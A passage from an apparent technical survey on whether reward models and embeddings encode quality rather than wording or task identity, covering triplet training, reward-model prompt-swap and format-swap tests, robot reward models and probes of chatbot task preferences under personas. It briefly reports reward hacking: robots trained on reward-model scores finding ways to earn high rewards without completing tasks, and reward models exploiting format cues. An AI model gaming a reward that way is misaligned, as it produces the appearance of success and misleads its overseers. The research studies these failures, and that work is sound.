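$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\big(1 + e^{-(\Delta_S + \lambda \Delta_T)}\big)\Big]$$

The paper's theorem assumes that, for any given stance parts of a triplet, the nuisance part on average favours the distractor or is neutral, and that it favours the distractor in at least some cases. Under this assumption, $R(\lambda) < R(1)$ whenever $0 \le \lambda < 1$. The proof first shows that increasing $\lambda$ slightly from 0 raises the loss, because the nuisance part favours the distractor on average. Since the loss is a convex function of $\lambda$, it then keeps rising. The result holds for any fixed weighting of the directions inside $S$,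 and training on the triplets doesn't require knowing where $S$ is.

The first step also explains why too much training is risky. If the loss is still rising at $\lambda = 0$, it must be lower just below zero. In the maths and medical example, any $\lambda$ below 0.04 gives the right ranking, but the loss keeps falling as $\lambda$ becomes negative. A scorer with a negative weight would treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement, which is wrong for most natural opinions. The researchers therefore stopped well before convergence, after 46 training steps on 750 triplets. Adjusting more parameters could also do harm. In a single run with four times the chosen adapter size, accuracy on natural triplets fell to 63.8%, below the untrained encoder's 65.2%.

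None of the training text came from the 11 datasets. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote opinions on 2,000 other political and social issues, and GPT-4o rewrote them. This method writes new negatives, whereas corrections for false negatives reweight or drop existing ones. Training raised sentence-T5-XL from 48.3% to 80.0% on hard triplets and from 65.2% to 68.6% on natural ones. The gain on natural triplets was uneven, with accuracy improving for 51.6% of the 442 test participants and getting worse for 31.2%. BGE-large and all-mpnet-base improved too, but wording still outweighed stance in most of their hard triplets.

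To find out which half of a hard triplet matters, the researchers rewrote 2,000 training opinions in all four combinations of stance and wording.

| Wording of the match | Wording of the distractor | Natural | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Same | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| Same | Same | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| New | New | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Same | New | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No training | | 65.2% | 48.3% |

Distractors that keep the original's wording account for most of the advantage on hard triplets, but the best result on natural triplets requires both halves. These distractors, like same-task negatives, differ from the anchor mainly in the property the embedding should capture. The choice of loss mattered far less: replacing Bradley-Terry with InfoNCE changed accuracy on natural triplets from 68.7% to 68.6%.

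The fourth row doesn't fit the theorem's explanation. In that row, wording favours the correct answer, so we wouldn't expect training to reduce the weight on wording, yet accuracy on hard triplets still rose by 22.8 points. Training probably also strengthened the preference part, which the theorem holds fixed. Breaking the link between stance and wording then added 8.8 points on hard triplets and 4.2 on natural ones. These results depend on the settings, which the researchers had chosen for hard triplets. When they tuned the settings separately for a similar set in which stance and wording agreed, accuracy was 67.0% on natural triplets and 59.3% on hard ones.

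### Reading preference from a frozen encoder

An encoder could fail the hard triplets because it has no information about stance or because other information outweighs it. To find out which, Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and learned a linear map $L$ from its vectors to 20 dimensions, using participants' votes. The score of a statement $x$ for a participant with anchor $a$ is then

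$$-\lVert L a - L x \rVert^2$$

so statements that land close to the participant's own text score highest. The researchers fitted a separate map for each dataset and tested it on other participants. Its average accuracy was 77.6% on natural triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, although it had never seen a hard triplet in training. Cosine similarity on the same frozen vectors had reached 65.2% and 48.3%.

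The embedding therefore encoded preference, but preference did not dominate the distances, as in the separate-directions layout. Preference was also easy to extract. A small neural network did worse than the linear map, at 73.5% and 66.5%. On natural data, about 50 labelled triplets from a topic were enough for the map to beat the encoder trained on hard triplets.

The hard-triplet figure is the stronger evidence. Three of the datasets have only five to ten statements each, so a map could do well on natural triplets partly by learning which statements most people like, but that wouldn't help with newly written texts.

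When the researchers fitted the maps to the encoder trained on hard triplets, accuracy was almost unchanged on natural triplets (78.0%) but rose to 87.4% on hard ones. They explain that a map fitted to natural votes picks up some directions for wording, because these help when wording and stance agree. Training the encoder first leaves fewer of these directions to pick up. So even a supervised readout can rely on wording without this showing in its test accuracy on natural data.

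Each dataset had its own map, so this experiment doesn't show that the same directions encode preference on every topic. The trained encoder gives some evidence that topics share directions, since it learned from other issues and still improved on 8 of the 11 datasets. It got worse on the other three, by 7.3 points on universal basic income. A direct test would be to fit a map to votes on abortion and apply it to opinions about the minimum wage.

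### Stance is not quality

Agreement with a person's stance differs from the quality of a behaviour. A participant may agree equally with a careful and a careless argument for the same side, and two people on opposite sides should get opposite rankings. The results show how embedding distances can hide a preference signal. They don't show what preference training puts into a vector, because the encoders were not reward models.

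Both rewrites also stay on the original's topic, so hard triplets set stance against wording but not against topic. A test that also sets value against topic would have to compare answers across tasks, as in the maths and medical example.

GPT-4o wrote the hard triplets for both training and testing, mostly from the same instructions. An encoder might score well by learning patterns in GPT-4o's writing, such as inserting "not" to reverse a stance, without representing stance in general. To check this, the researchers trained on rewrites made with two other sets of instructions, or written by GPT-4o-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy on hard triplets stayed between 79.2% and 80.6%, but GPT-4o still wrote all the test triplets. The gain on natural votes avoids this problem but is only 3.4 points.

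### Rewriting answers for reward models

Tests on reward models usually use scores instead of distances. A score that reflects quality should change little when only the style changes, and should fall when a good answer is paired with the wrong prompt.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed the preference pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. When a language model paraphrased the prompt and both answers, the accuracy of a standard reward model fell by about 5 points on chat and on reasoning, 6.6 on difficult chat questions and 11.8 on safety. Some of the loss may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. Averaged over all the changes, the loss was larger on chat (15.3 points), difficult chat questions (16.6) and reasoning (20.7), but smaller on safety (9.2).

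Paraphrasing both answers removes a cue but doesn't make it favour the worse answer. Another change in the same benchmark does, so it is a real conflict test. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could rank every pair correctly from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Format evidently contributed to the original score, but it wasn't the only factor, since a model that relied on it entirely would have fallen to zero.

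They also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. It was less accurate than the standard model on the original chat pairs (90.5% against 93.6%) but more accurate on the altered pairs (82.6% against 78.3%). The improvement extended to changes not seen in training, such as added quotation marks and typing errors. But on paraphrased reasoning pairs, it lost slightly more accuracy than the standard model did.

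### Pairing answers with the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the most extensive prompt-swap test, on HelpSteer2's validation set. They scored each answer under its own prompt, three rewordings of that prompt, four other prompts chosen at random, and three prompts that asked for something else on a related subject. The table gives the changes in score, measured in standard deviations of each model's ordinary scores.

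| Reward model | Fall, random prompt | Own prompt scores highest | Fall, related prompt | Shift, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| URM-8B | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 | 0.12 |

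By chance, an answer's own prompt would score higher than four random prompts 20% of the time. Replacing the prompt with a random one changed the score 8 to 28 times as much as a rewording did. Replacing it with a related prompt lowered the score less, but still by more than one standard deviation, so the scores depended on more than the broad subject.

The free constant $c(x)$ could distort this test because it changes when prompts are swapped, but these changes should roughly cancel out over many random swaps. In a control that supports this, the researchers replaced every answer with the same polite, empty reply, and the original prompt beat the random ones only 19% to 21% of the time. With related prompts, two of the six models still favoured the original for the empty reply, so part of their fall in that column does not depend on the answer.

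Bradley-Terry training doesn't include answers under the wrong prompt, but models trained this way still score answers lower when the prompt is wrong. In matched models with 1.7 billion parameters, a random wrong prompt lowered the score by 2.00 standard deviations after Bradley-Terry training and by 2.75 after training on numerical ratings. The two kinds of model ranked held-out preference pairs about equally well (75% and 74%), so ranking accuracy wouldn't have revealed the difference.

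The result also depends on the position at which the model computes its score. Five of the six reward models normally receive a special marker at the end of the answer. Without it, the drop in score under a random prompt shrank from 3.25 to 0.28 standard deviations in URM-8B and from 3.16 to 0.51 in Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B. Researchers who took a vector from the wrong position could easily conclude that a reward model ignores the prompt.

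A large fall in the score shows that it depends on whether the answer fits the prompt. The model needs information about the task to judge this, but it uses that information for evaluation, since an answer to a different question is a bad answer. The fall doesn't show that the model can separate good answers from bad ones when both fit the prompt. The decoder that recovered prompts from answers was also sensitive to relevance, yet it ranked chosen and rejected answers no better than chance.

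### Removing the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined how reward models choose between answers to the same question. A small chatbot wrote eight solutions to each maths problem, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table shows how often the pick was correct, averaged over four collections of problems. The outcome model learned from final answers, and the process model from individual steps.

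| What the reward model received | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one solution only | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Solutions with their own question | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solutions without a question | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Solutions with another question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The reward models kept more than 70% of the benefit of selection without the question but lost all of it with the wrong question. A stronger 7-billion-parameter reward model, choosing among 16 solutions from a better chatbot, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its picks were correct 67.4% of the time with the question, 67.2% without it and 64.7% with the wrong one, compared with 64.4% for a single solution.

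Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score a solution on whether it is coherent, not on whether it solves the problem. The first comparison fits this conclusion but has a simpler explanation. A written solution usually repeats the numbers it needs, and an algebra slip is visible without the question. The second comparison counts against the conclusion, because if the models scored only coherence, a wrong question would do no more harm than a missing one. Also, none of the solutions is correct for the wrong question, so a model that checked them against it would have no basis for scoring the original problem's correct solution higher.

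Removing the prompt had a larger effect when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared answers to different prompts. On HelpSteer, a model's average score for a prompt's answers correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. The correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when they replaced every prompt with one generic instruction. For open-ended requests, the answer alone shows much less of what makes it good.

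### Prompt details that should and shouldn't matter

Sensitivity to the prompt isn't always desirable. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changes only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt and keeps the answer identical. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B gave systematically higher scores under the white and male versions. Apart from this bias, each answer scored higher under the version a chatbot had written it for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender on the model's own scale. Nothing in the answers needed to change with the person's race or gender, so this increase probably reflects a match with the prompt rather than better quality.

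*RMGAP* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which a change to the prompt should reverse the ranking. It starts from four answers in different styles and pairs each with a prompt for which it is the best answer. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always scored one style highest would be right for only one prompt in four. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0%, and the older Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B 64.7%. The older model scored lower here but had the larger fall under random wrong prompts, so detecting an off-topic answer is a different skill from judging which of several relevant answers best meets a request.

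## Robots and simulated control, where success can be checked

A robot told to put a bowl on the table either gets it there or doesn't, whereas chatbot prompts rarely have such a clear test of success. Researchers also know which instruction the robot received, so they can measure separately whether a reward model matches a video to its instruction and whether it can tell success from failure on the same instruction. The *CLARIFY* experiments don't allow this comparison because each used a single task.

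A video-instruction matrix measures how well a reward model matches videos to instructions. Researchers collect one successful video for each of several tasks, have the model reward every video under every instruction, and compute the share of each instruction's total reward that goes to the correct video. With ten tasks, a model that ignores the instruction averages 10%. A model that only recognises tasks can reach 100%, because every video shows a success.

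To measure evaluation, researchers compare attempts at the same task, often with Kendall's coefficient:

$$\tau_a = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Ties add nothing to the numerator of $\tau_a$, so a model that gives every on-task video a reward of 1 and every other video 0 gets a perfect matrix but a $\tau_a$ of 0.

Identifying the task and evaluating success overlap when a robot picks up the wrong object, because the robot fails its instruction by doing what another instruction might ask for. Failures with the right object, such as dropping it halfway, are a stricter test of evaluation.

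### Three kinds of comparison in Robometer

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million videos of people and 21 types of robot. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that processes images and text. The reward model receives an instruction and two eight-frame videos. After each frame of the first video, it computes a vector from which small networks predict how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and whether it is complete. After both videos, it computes another vector, from which a third network predicts which video follows the instruction better.

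The vectors for the first video describe a single behaviour, so they are preference embeddings in the usual sense. The final vector describes a comparison of the two videos. When Liang and colleagues replaced this joint comparison with a Bradley-Terry loss, which scores each video separately, $\tau_a$ fell from 0.64 to 0.33. They think the joint version works better because the network can process both videos at once.

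Few robot datasets contain human preference labels, so the researchers built comparisons from three sources.

| Source | Preferred video | Rejected video | Is recognising the task enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different outcomes | Better attempt at the instruction | Worse attempt at the same instruction | No |
| Different tasks | Video of the instructed task | Video of another task | Yes |
| Rewound video | Part of a successful video | The same part, with some or all of it played backwards | No |

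For the different-task comparisons, the researchers pick one of the two videos' instructions at random. A model that ignores the instruction is therefore right only half the time, but a model can still choose correctly by matching the video to the instruction, without judging how well the robot performed. The rejected video is like a negative from another task in the $K$-task example, where a task code alone was enough. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, which makes it harder to rely on the look of a particular laboratory.

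In a rewound pair, the robot, room and object are the same in both videos. The rejected video ends further from the goal, but it also contains reversed motion, such as water flowing up out of a cup. A model could learn to detect reversed motion without learning what the task requires. Only the different-outcome comparisons use real failures, and in these a model can't identify the better video from the task or the direction of time. The researchers also gave all videos the same number of frames so that a model couldn't use length to judge quality.

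The model was tested on six sets of videos from three universities, none of which had appeared in training. Each set supplied 500 pairs of videos from different tasks and 500 pairs of different quality. The model was right on 97.6% of the different-task pairs and 82.5% of the different-quality pairs, so it made about seven times as many errors on the quality pairs. On one set, it got every different-task pair right but only 75.0% of the different-quality pairs. An older method, in which GPT-5 mini compares only the last frames, scored 65.1% on different-task pairs and 55.5% on different-quality pairs.

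Of the models compared, Robometer also had the matrix with the strongest contrast between correct and incorrect video-instruction pairs. Its $\tau_a$ was 0.64, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two versions of RoboReward, the strongest competitor. If there are no ties, a $\tau_a$ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order, which is close to the 82.5% from direct comparisons.

The model therefore has evaluative information that works in unfamiliar scenes, although it is better at recognising the task. These tests don't show whether the vectors have one quality direction shared across tasks, because the networks that compute progress and success are nonlinear and could use a different direction for each kind of task. Finding a shared direction would require a linear probe trained on some tasks and tested on others.

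### What each source contributes

Liang and colleagues retrained the model several times, leaving out a different source each time. The table gives results on the unfamiliar videos. The reward gap is the average reward for successes minus the average for failures. The last column gives the correlation between predicted reward and time within successful videos.

| Training comparisons | Ranking ($\tau_a$) | Reward gap | Correlation with time |
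|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 0.643 | 0.320 | 0.945 |
| No different outcomes | 0.585 | 0.235 | 0.915 |
| No different tasks | 0.560 | 0.260 | 0.930 |
| No rewound videos | 0.480 | 0.150 | 0.860 |

Rewound videos made the largest difference, even though they contain no real failures. Surprisingly, removing the different-task comparisons hurt ranking slightly more than removing the different-outcome comparisons. One possible reason is that some failures involve the wrong object, so checking whether the video matches the instruction helps detect them. The difference could also be due to chance, since the paper reports only one figure per model. On LIBERO-90, a collection of simulated tasks, removing the different-outcome comparisons hurt more, with $\tau_a$ at 0.890, compared with 0.903 without the different-task comparisons.

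According to the paper, different-task comparisons mainly tie the reward to the instruction. The ablation doesn't test this directly, because it measures ranking within a task and includes no video-instruction matrix for the model trained without those comparisons.

Another experiment shows that a model can follow the course of a successful attempt even if it can't recognise a failure. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen model on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections. The fine-tuned model's rewards correlated with time at 0.73, but its $\tau_a$ was only 0.10. Robometer, without training on RoboFAC, had a lower correlation with time (0.65) but a much higher $\tau_a$ (0.44). Progress and elapsed time are almost the same in a successful video, so a high correlation with time doesn't show that a model evaluates what the robot is doing.

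The LIBERO experiments also test held-out tasks. A model trained on successes and failures from four groups of tasks reached a $\tau_a$ of 0.92 on LIBERO-90, which contains other tasks. It reached 0.74 without the failures in training and 0.63 with progress prediction alone. But the researchers had made the failures in both the training and test sets by adding random noise to the movements of successful demonstrations, so the model could have relied on unsteady movement, a descriptive cue that carried over to the new tasks. The six sets of unfamiliar videos are better evidence on this point because their failures didn't come from that procedure.

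### Changing the instruction instead of the video

In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created negative examples from successful videos by rewriting their instructions. Their model scores an attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success). A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 under its own instruction. The same video gets partial credit if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a 1 if the instruction is to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the new instructions, another language model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the scores. The researchers also cut successful videos short to create unfinished attempts.

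A model can't score the rewritten examples from the video alone, because the same video has different scores when paired with different instructions. But each video shows a robot completing some task competently, so the rewritten instructions teach the model to notice finer mismatches between instruction and outcome, but not to recognize a fumbled grasp.

The table shows the average error on the five-point scale for the 4-billion-parameter model. RoboArena consists of human-scored attempts by robot control programs, including natural failures.

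| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or rewritten instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Artificial negatives greatly reduced the overall error but made no clear difference on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which all come from one type of robot, are too narrow for a general reward model. Dataset identity could also explain the pattern. Without artificial negatives, every training video from outside RoboArena has a score of 5, so a model could learn to give a 5 to anything that looks like those datasets. It would then do badly on the negative test videos from those datasets, while its accuracy on RoboArena would stay the same.

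The same procedure also produced the negatives from those datasets for both training and testing, although people checked the test labels. The reduction in error is good evidence that the model learned to compare outcomes with instructions, but weaker evidence that it can recognise natural failures on new robots.

RoboReward's scores were still accurate enough for robots to learn from. With rewards from the 8-billion-parameter version, a robot's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With human rewards, the success rates were 75% and 90%.

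When Liang and colleagues used RoboReward to train a robot arm in a cluttered scene, it frequently gave the highest score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object. These scores ended attempts early and reinforced the mistakes. The robot reached a success rate of 55% with RoboReward, compared with 85% with Robometer. The rewritten instructions were supposed to teach RoboReward to penalise handling the wrong object, among other errors, so training on such negatives doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise them in a new scene.

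Lee and colleagues document more attempts that a competing model, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, misjudged. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed attempt, it correctly identified the drawer, the handle and the surrounding objects, but also reported a firm grasp and a pull that the video didn't show. It had recognised the scene and the likely task, and described how that task usually ends.

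### States that look like success

Training a robot on a reward model's scores is a harder test of the model, because the robot tries many behaviours and repeats those the model overrates. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robots tried to learn 40 tasks, starting from random movements, with the reward model as their only feedback. The model writes a short explanation of what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. Robots trained with its rewards succeeded at least 50% of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks with GPT-5's rewards.

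The researchers then examined 100 attempts by hand to classify the errors of different models. In 15% of SOLE-R1's failures, the main problem was an appearance shortcut, where the model gave credit because the scene resembled success, for example when the gripper was near a handle or an object was lined up with its container. The figure was 18% to 21% for GPT-5 and two Gemini models, but these differences are too small to interpret with 100 attempts across all the models. False reports of success differed more, accounting for 9% of SOLE-R1's failures and 35% to 42% of the other models'.

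An appearance shortcut, such as recognising that the gripper is near a drawer handle, identifies a stage of the task, which is different from both task identity and evaluation. The gripper is near the handle in both successful and failed attempts, so its position doesn't show whether the robot will open the drawer. The training labels may have encouraged this shortcut. For simulated videos, Schroeder and colleagues calculated progress partly from the distance between gripper and object, so moving closer to a handle counted as progress even if the robot never pulled it.

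Schroeder and colleagues also trained a version only on expert videos and partly reversed copies of them, without the unsuccessful attempts they had generated in simulation. Robots trained with this version more often found ways to earn high rewards without completing the task. Reversed video had been the most useful source in Robometer's ablation, but that ablation ranked existing videos and kept the other two sources. Their result suggests that reversed video doesn't cover the range of failures a robot produces while learning.

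### Describing the behaviour before judging it

Telling a model the instruction can bias it towards judging that the robot succeeded. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and told it that the robot was unfolding one. The model didn't point out the mismatch, and wrote a program that rewarded the amount of change between frames, so any movement counted as progress.

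Their method, D&A, splits the judgement into steps. A model first uses the video and the instruction to list the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones. It then describes what happens to those objects without seeing the instruction. In a separate step, it uses the description and the instruction to write down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that criterion. The method uses text instead of an embedding, but it explicitly separates description from evaluation.

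The researchers tested each part on Robometer's set of unfamiliar videos.

| Instruction hidden from the describer | Object list | Success criterion | Ranking ($\tau_a$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.486 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.561 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.343 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.457 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.546 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.626 |

Hiding the instruction made the ranking worse unless the describer had a list of objects. Memmel and colleagues explain that without the list, the description left out objects that mattered for the task or made them impossible to identify. So a description can be accurate and still lack the information needed for evaluation. The object list specifies what to mention without revealing what the robot was supposed to do.

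They also computed video-instruction matrices. The specially trained reward models separated correct from incorrect pairs, as D&A did, while other methods that relied on untrained models did not. But separating the pairs well didn't prevent errors in scoring attempts at the same task. In one failed attempt at "hit the enter key", the gripper came close to the correct key without pressing it. Robometer gave this attempt almost the same score as a successful one, and RoboReward and SOLE-R1 scored it as a success. D&A gave the failure a reward near 0 and the success a reward near 1.

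On the researchers' benchmark of 54 videos, half of them failures, D&A had a $\tau_a$ of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for Robometer and 0.43 for RoboReward. Part of D&A's score comes from the underlying model, which scored about 0.44 when asked directly. With GPT-6 Astra, D&A scored 0.71 on the unfamiliar videos, compared with 0.64 for Robometer.

### When the task is the target

In offline meta-reinforcement learning, the embedding should capture task identity, as it should for the simulated robots that had to recognise their task. The agent learns from recorded data on many tasks, and an encoder then identifies a new task from a short record of states, actions and rewards. The data for each task come from a behaviour policy, the program or person that controlled the agent during recording. If each task had its own policy, the encoder can identify the task from the policy's typical actions.

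*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Yuan and Lu, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that has to reach a goal on a plane. Tasks differ only in where the goal is, and in the training data the agent always heads for it. An encoder that compares whole paths can therefore tell the tasks apart by the agent's direction and ignore the rewards. If one goal is on the left and the other is on the right, this encoder identifies every training task correctly. But if a new policy explores to the right when the goal is on the left, the encoder wrongly identifies the task as the one with the goal on the right.

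Their method, CORRO, changes the negatives. It encodes single steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The anchor and the positive are two steps from the same task. A negative has the anchor's state and action but the reward and next state of another task. The loss is InfoNCE with cosine similarity.

An encoder that stores only the state and action gives each negative the same vector as the anchor, which makes the negatives more similar to the anchor than the positive is. To lower the loss, the encoder has to use the reward and the next state. For example, two tasks might have goals at −1 and 1, with a reward of minus the distance to the goal. The same step from 0 to 0.1 then earns −0.9 when the goal is on the right and −1.1 when it is on the left, so only the reward identifies the task.

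This is the same construction as using a good answer to another task as the positive and a bad answer to the anchor's task as the negative. In both cases, the unwanted information makes the negative look like the better match.

Recorded data rarely contain the same state and action in several tasks, so CORRO must generate its negatives. One version trains a model on data from all tasks to produce plausible rewards and next states. Another changes the rewards at random, which helps when the tasks' data have little overlap. The contrastive loss applies only to the vectors for single steps. Another network combines these vectors into one task vector and learns along with the agent, so the policy's behavior could still influence how that network weights the steps.

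Yuan and Lu tested CORRO by having its encoder identify a new task from data collected by a policy unlike those in the training data. In simulations of a point robot and several locomotion problems, CORRO handled such policies much better than earlier methods did, and also better than an encoder trained on the true task descriptions. Correct task labels don't solve the problem, because an encoder can predict them from the policy's movements as easily as from the rewards.

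Later remedies change the training in other ways. Adversarial methods train the encoder on data generated to mislead it about the task, so that it can't rely on the policy's typical behavior. Entropy-based methods train the encoder so that its task vector contains as little information as possible about the actions the policy would take.

### When data quality differs between tasks

Behaviour policies differ in skill, so a task encoder that records which policy was used may be recording quality. If a skilled policy succeeded 90% of the time on one task and a clumsy one succeeded 10% of the time on another, task and quality would be correlated, as they were when most maths answers were good and most medical ones bad. A vector that stores only the task would be enough to predict success with 90% accuracy, but accuracy would fall to 10% if the policies swapped tasks in the test data.

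A high score on a task probe or a quality probe is therefore hard to interpret if skill varies between tasks in the same way in the training and test data. Researchers can avoid this by having both policies attempt both tasks, or by testing on data in which the better policy attempted the other task. Penalising the encoder for storing the unwanted factor is riskier because it can also damage the information they want to keep, as it did with the chest X-rays.

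Robometer's different-outcome comparisons avoid the problem within each pair, but they are available for only part of its training data. The seven datasets that Liang and colleagues list as mixing successes and failures contain about 140,000 of the 1.06 million videos, and nearly three-quarters of those come from simulators. Most of the other datasets contain only successful demonstrations, so a model could learn to expect success whenever it sees their robots and rooms.

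Franka arms appear in several of the datasets with failures, and Robometer correctly ranked 75.0% and 85.4% of different-quality pairs on two sets of unfamiliar Franka videos. On videos of two types of robot that were absent from training, the SO-101 and the Trossen, it correctly ranked 90.0% and 76.2%. Training on a robot's failures therefore gave no consistent advantage, which suggests that some of what the model learned about failure carries over between robots. This comparison is rough because the sets also differ in their tasks. A firmer test would use the same tasks and kinds of failure on both familiar and unfamiliar robots.

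## Changing the context and steering the model

In RoboReward's training data, the same video gets different scores under different instructions. Researchers can use a similar idea to test whether a direction in a model's activations represents value. They keep the task fixed, change how the model evaluates it, and check whether the activations along that direction change too. They can then alter the activations along that direction and see whether the model's choices change.

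### Why the evaluation has to change

Suppose a chatbot always picks benign requests over harmful ones. Each request then has one fixed value, so a vector that records only the content predicts every choice, and collecting more choices doesn't help distinguish content from value. Researchers can separate the two by telling the chatbot to adopt a persona, such as a villain who prefers harmful requests.

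| Request | Content entry | Value entry, usual assistant | Value entry, villain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Benign | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe trained on the usual assistant can't distinguish the descriptive entry from the evaluative one, because one is always the negative of the other. If the probe relies on both equally, it scores the harmful request at −1 and the benign one at 1 for the assistant, but scores both at 0 for the villain. So if the gap between the two scores only shrinks, the probe may still rely partly on the evaluative entry. The gap reverses only if the probe relies more on the evaluative entry than on the descriptive one.

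If the persona's effect were purely additive, it would cancel in this gap, just as a prompt's additive effect cancels within a preference pair. Any change in the gap therefore means the model has combined the persona with the request before the probe reads the vector.

### A utility for each task

Gilg and colleagues applied this logic to two chatbots, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed each model pairs of tasks and let it choose which one to do. The tasks included everyday requests, competition maths and harmful requests. From the choices, they fitted a utility $\mu$ to each task with a Thurstone model, in which

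$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

This resembles the Bradley-Terry model, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. Because the comparisons are between tasks, the utilities share a common scale, which preference pairs from the same prompt can't provide.

The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and called the resulting direction the preference vector. Because they used language models that were already trained, rather than a reward model or contrastive preference training, the vector shows what a language model can represent but not what those kinds of training put into an embedding. The utilities also describe which tasks a model picks, such as a maths problem over a story, rather than how it judges the quality of an answer.

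Probes trained on 13 topics predicted utilities on a fourteenth with a correlation of 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen, compared with 0.867 and 0.943 on new tasks from familiar topics. Some of this generalization may reflect descriptive content rather than evaluation. The topics include harmful requests, security and legal questions, and attempts to manipulate the model, so a probe not trained on one of them can still learn from the others that risky content has low utility.

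For comparison, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe to predict the same utilities from vectors produced by Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an off-the-shelf text encoder. Probes on the chatbots' own activations predicted better for both models, by a wider margin on unseen topics. This is only indirect evidence of evaluation, because a large chatbot's activations may also contain more useful detail about the tasks than a smaller encoder's vectors do.

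Another experiment tests sharing more directly. The researchers applied INLP to Gemma's activations, removing each probe's direction before training the next. The new probes predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well as the first, but on unseen topics the correlation collapsed after the first removal. Many directions therefore predict Gemma's choices on familiar topics, but the part that generalizes to unseen topics is concentrated in a single direction.

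### Under an evil persona

To change the evaluation, the researchers told Gemma to play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and despises helping people. They used about 500 harmful requests, each paired with a benign rewrite, and read the probe at the end of the assistant's turn, on text they had supplied. On average, the harmful items scored 4.52 lower than the benign ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. With the text encoder, the harmful items still scored lower under the persona, but the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01.

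A rough calculation puts the two results on one scale. Suppose each gap is the sum of a descriptive part $D$, which stays fixed, and an evaluative part $V$, which the evil persona exactly reverses. For Gemma,

$$D + V = -4.52, \qquad D - V = 1.15$$

which gives $D = -1.69$ and $V = -2.84$. Evaluation would then account for 63% of the default gap in Gemma and, by the same calculation, 34% in the text encoder. The assumptions are crude, and a long persona prompt could shrink the encoder's gap just by diluting the request. Still, the two may differ less than the change of sign suggests.

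The reversal for harm also appeared in only one setting. When the researchers read the probe at the end of the user's turn, or used Qwen, the gap between harmful and benign requests shrank but did not reverse. At the user's turn, the text encoder separated harmful from benign requests better than the preference vector did. The encoder's readings also shifted with the persona on true and false statements. Gilg and colleagues reply that the encoder's probe was trained on the same utilities, so both probes capture some evaluative structure. They argue that the probes differ in how far their readings move with the persona, most clearly in the reversal for harm.

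In Gemma, true claims scored 1.9 standard deviations above false ones, but 1.84 below them when the prompt gave the model a compulsive liar persona. In Qwen, Democratic and Republican personas reversed the scores for political statements.

A finer test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from a fascination with TED talks on AI to boredom with them. Among 50 tasks, the probe responded most strongly on the one that matched the interest in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions of the biography mention the same topic, so topic matching alone can't explain this. But the biography explicitly describes what the character likes, and the probe could be detecting that description.

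### Steering the choice

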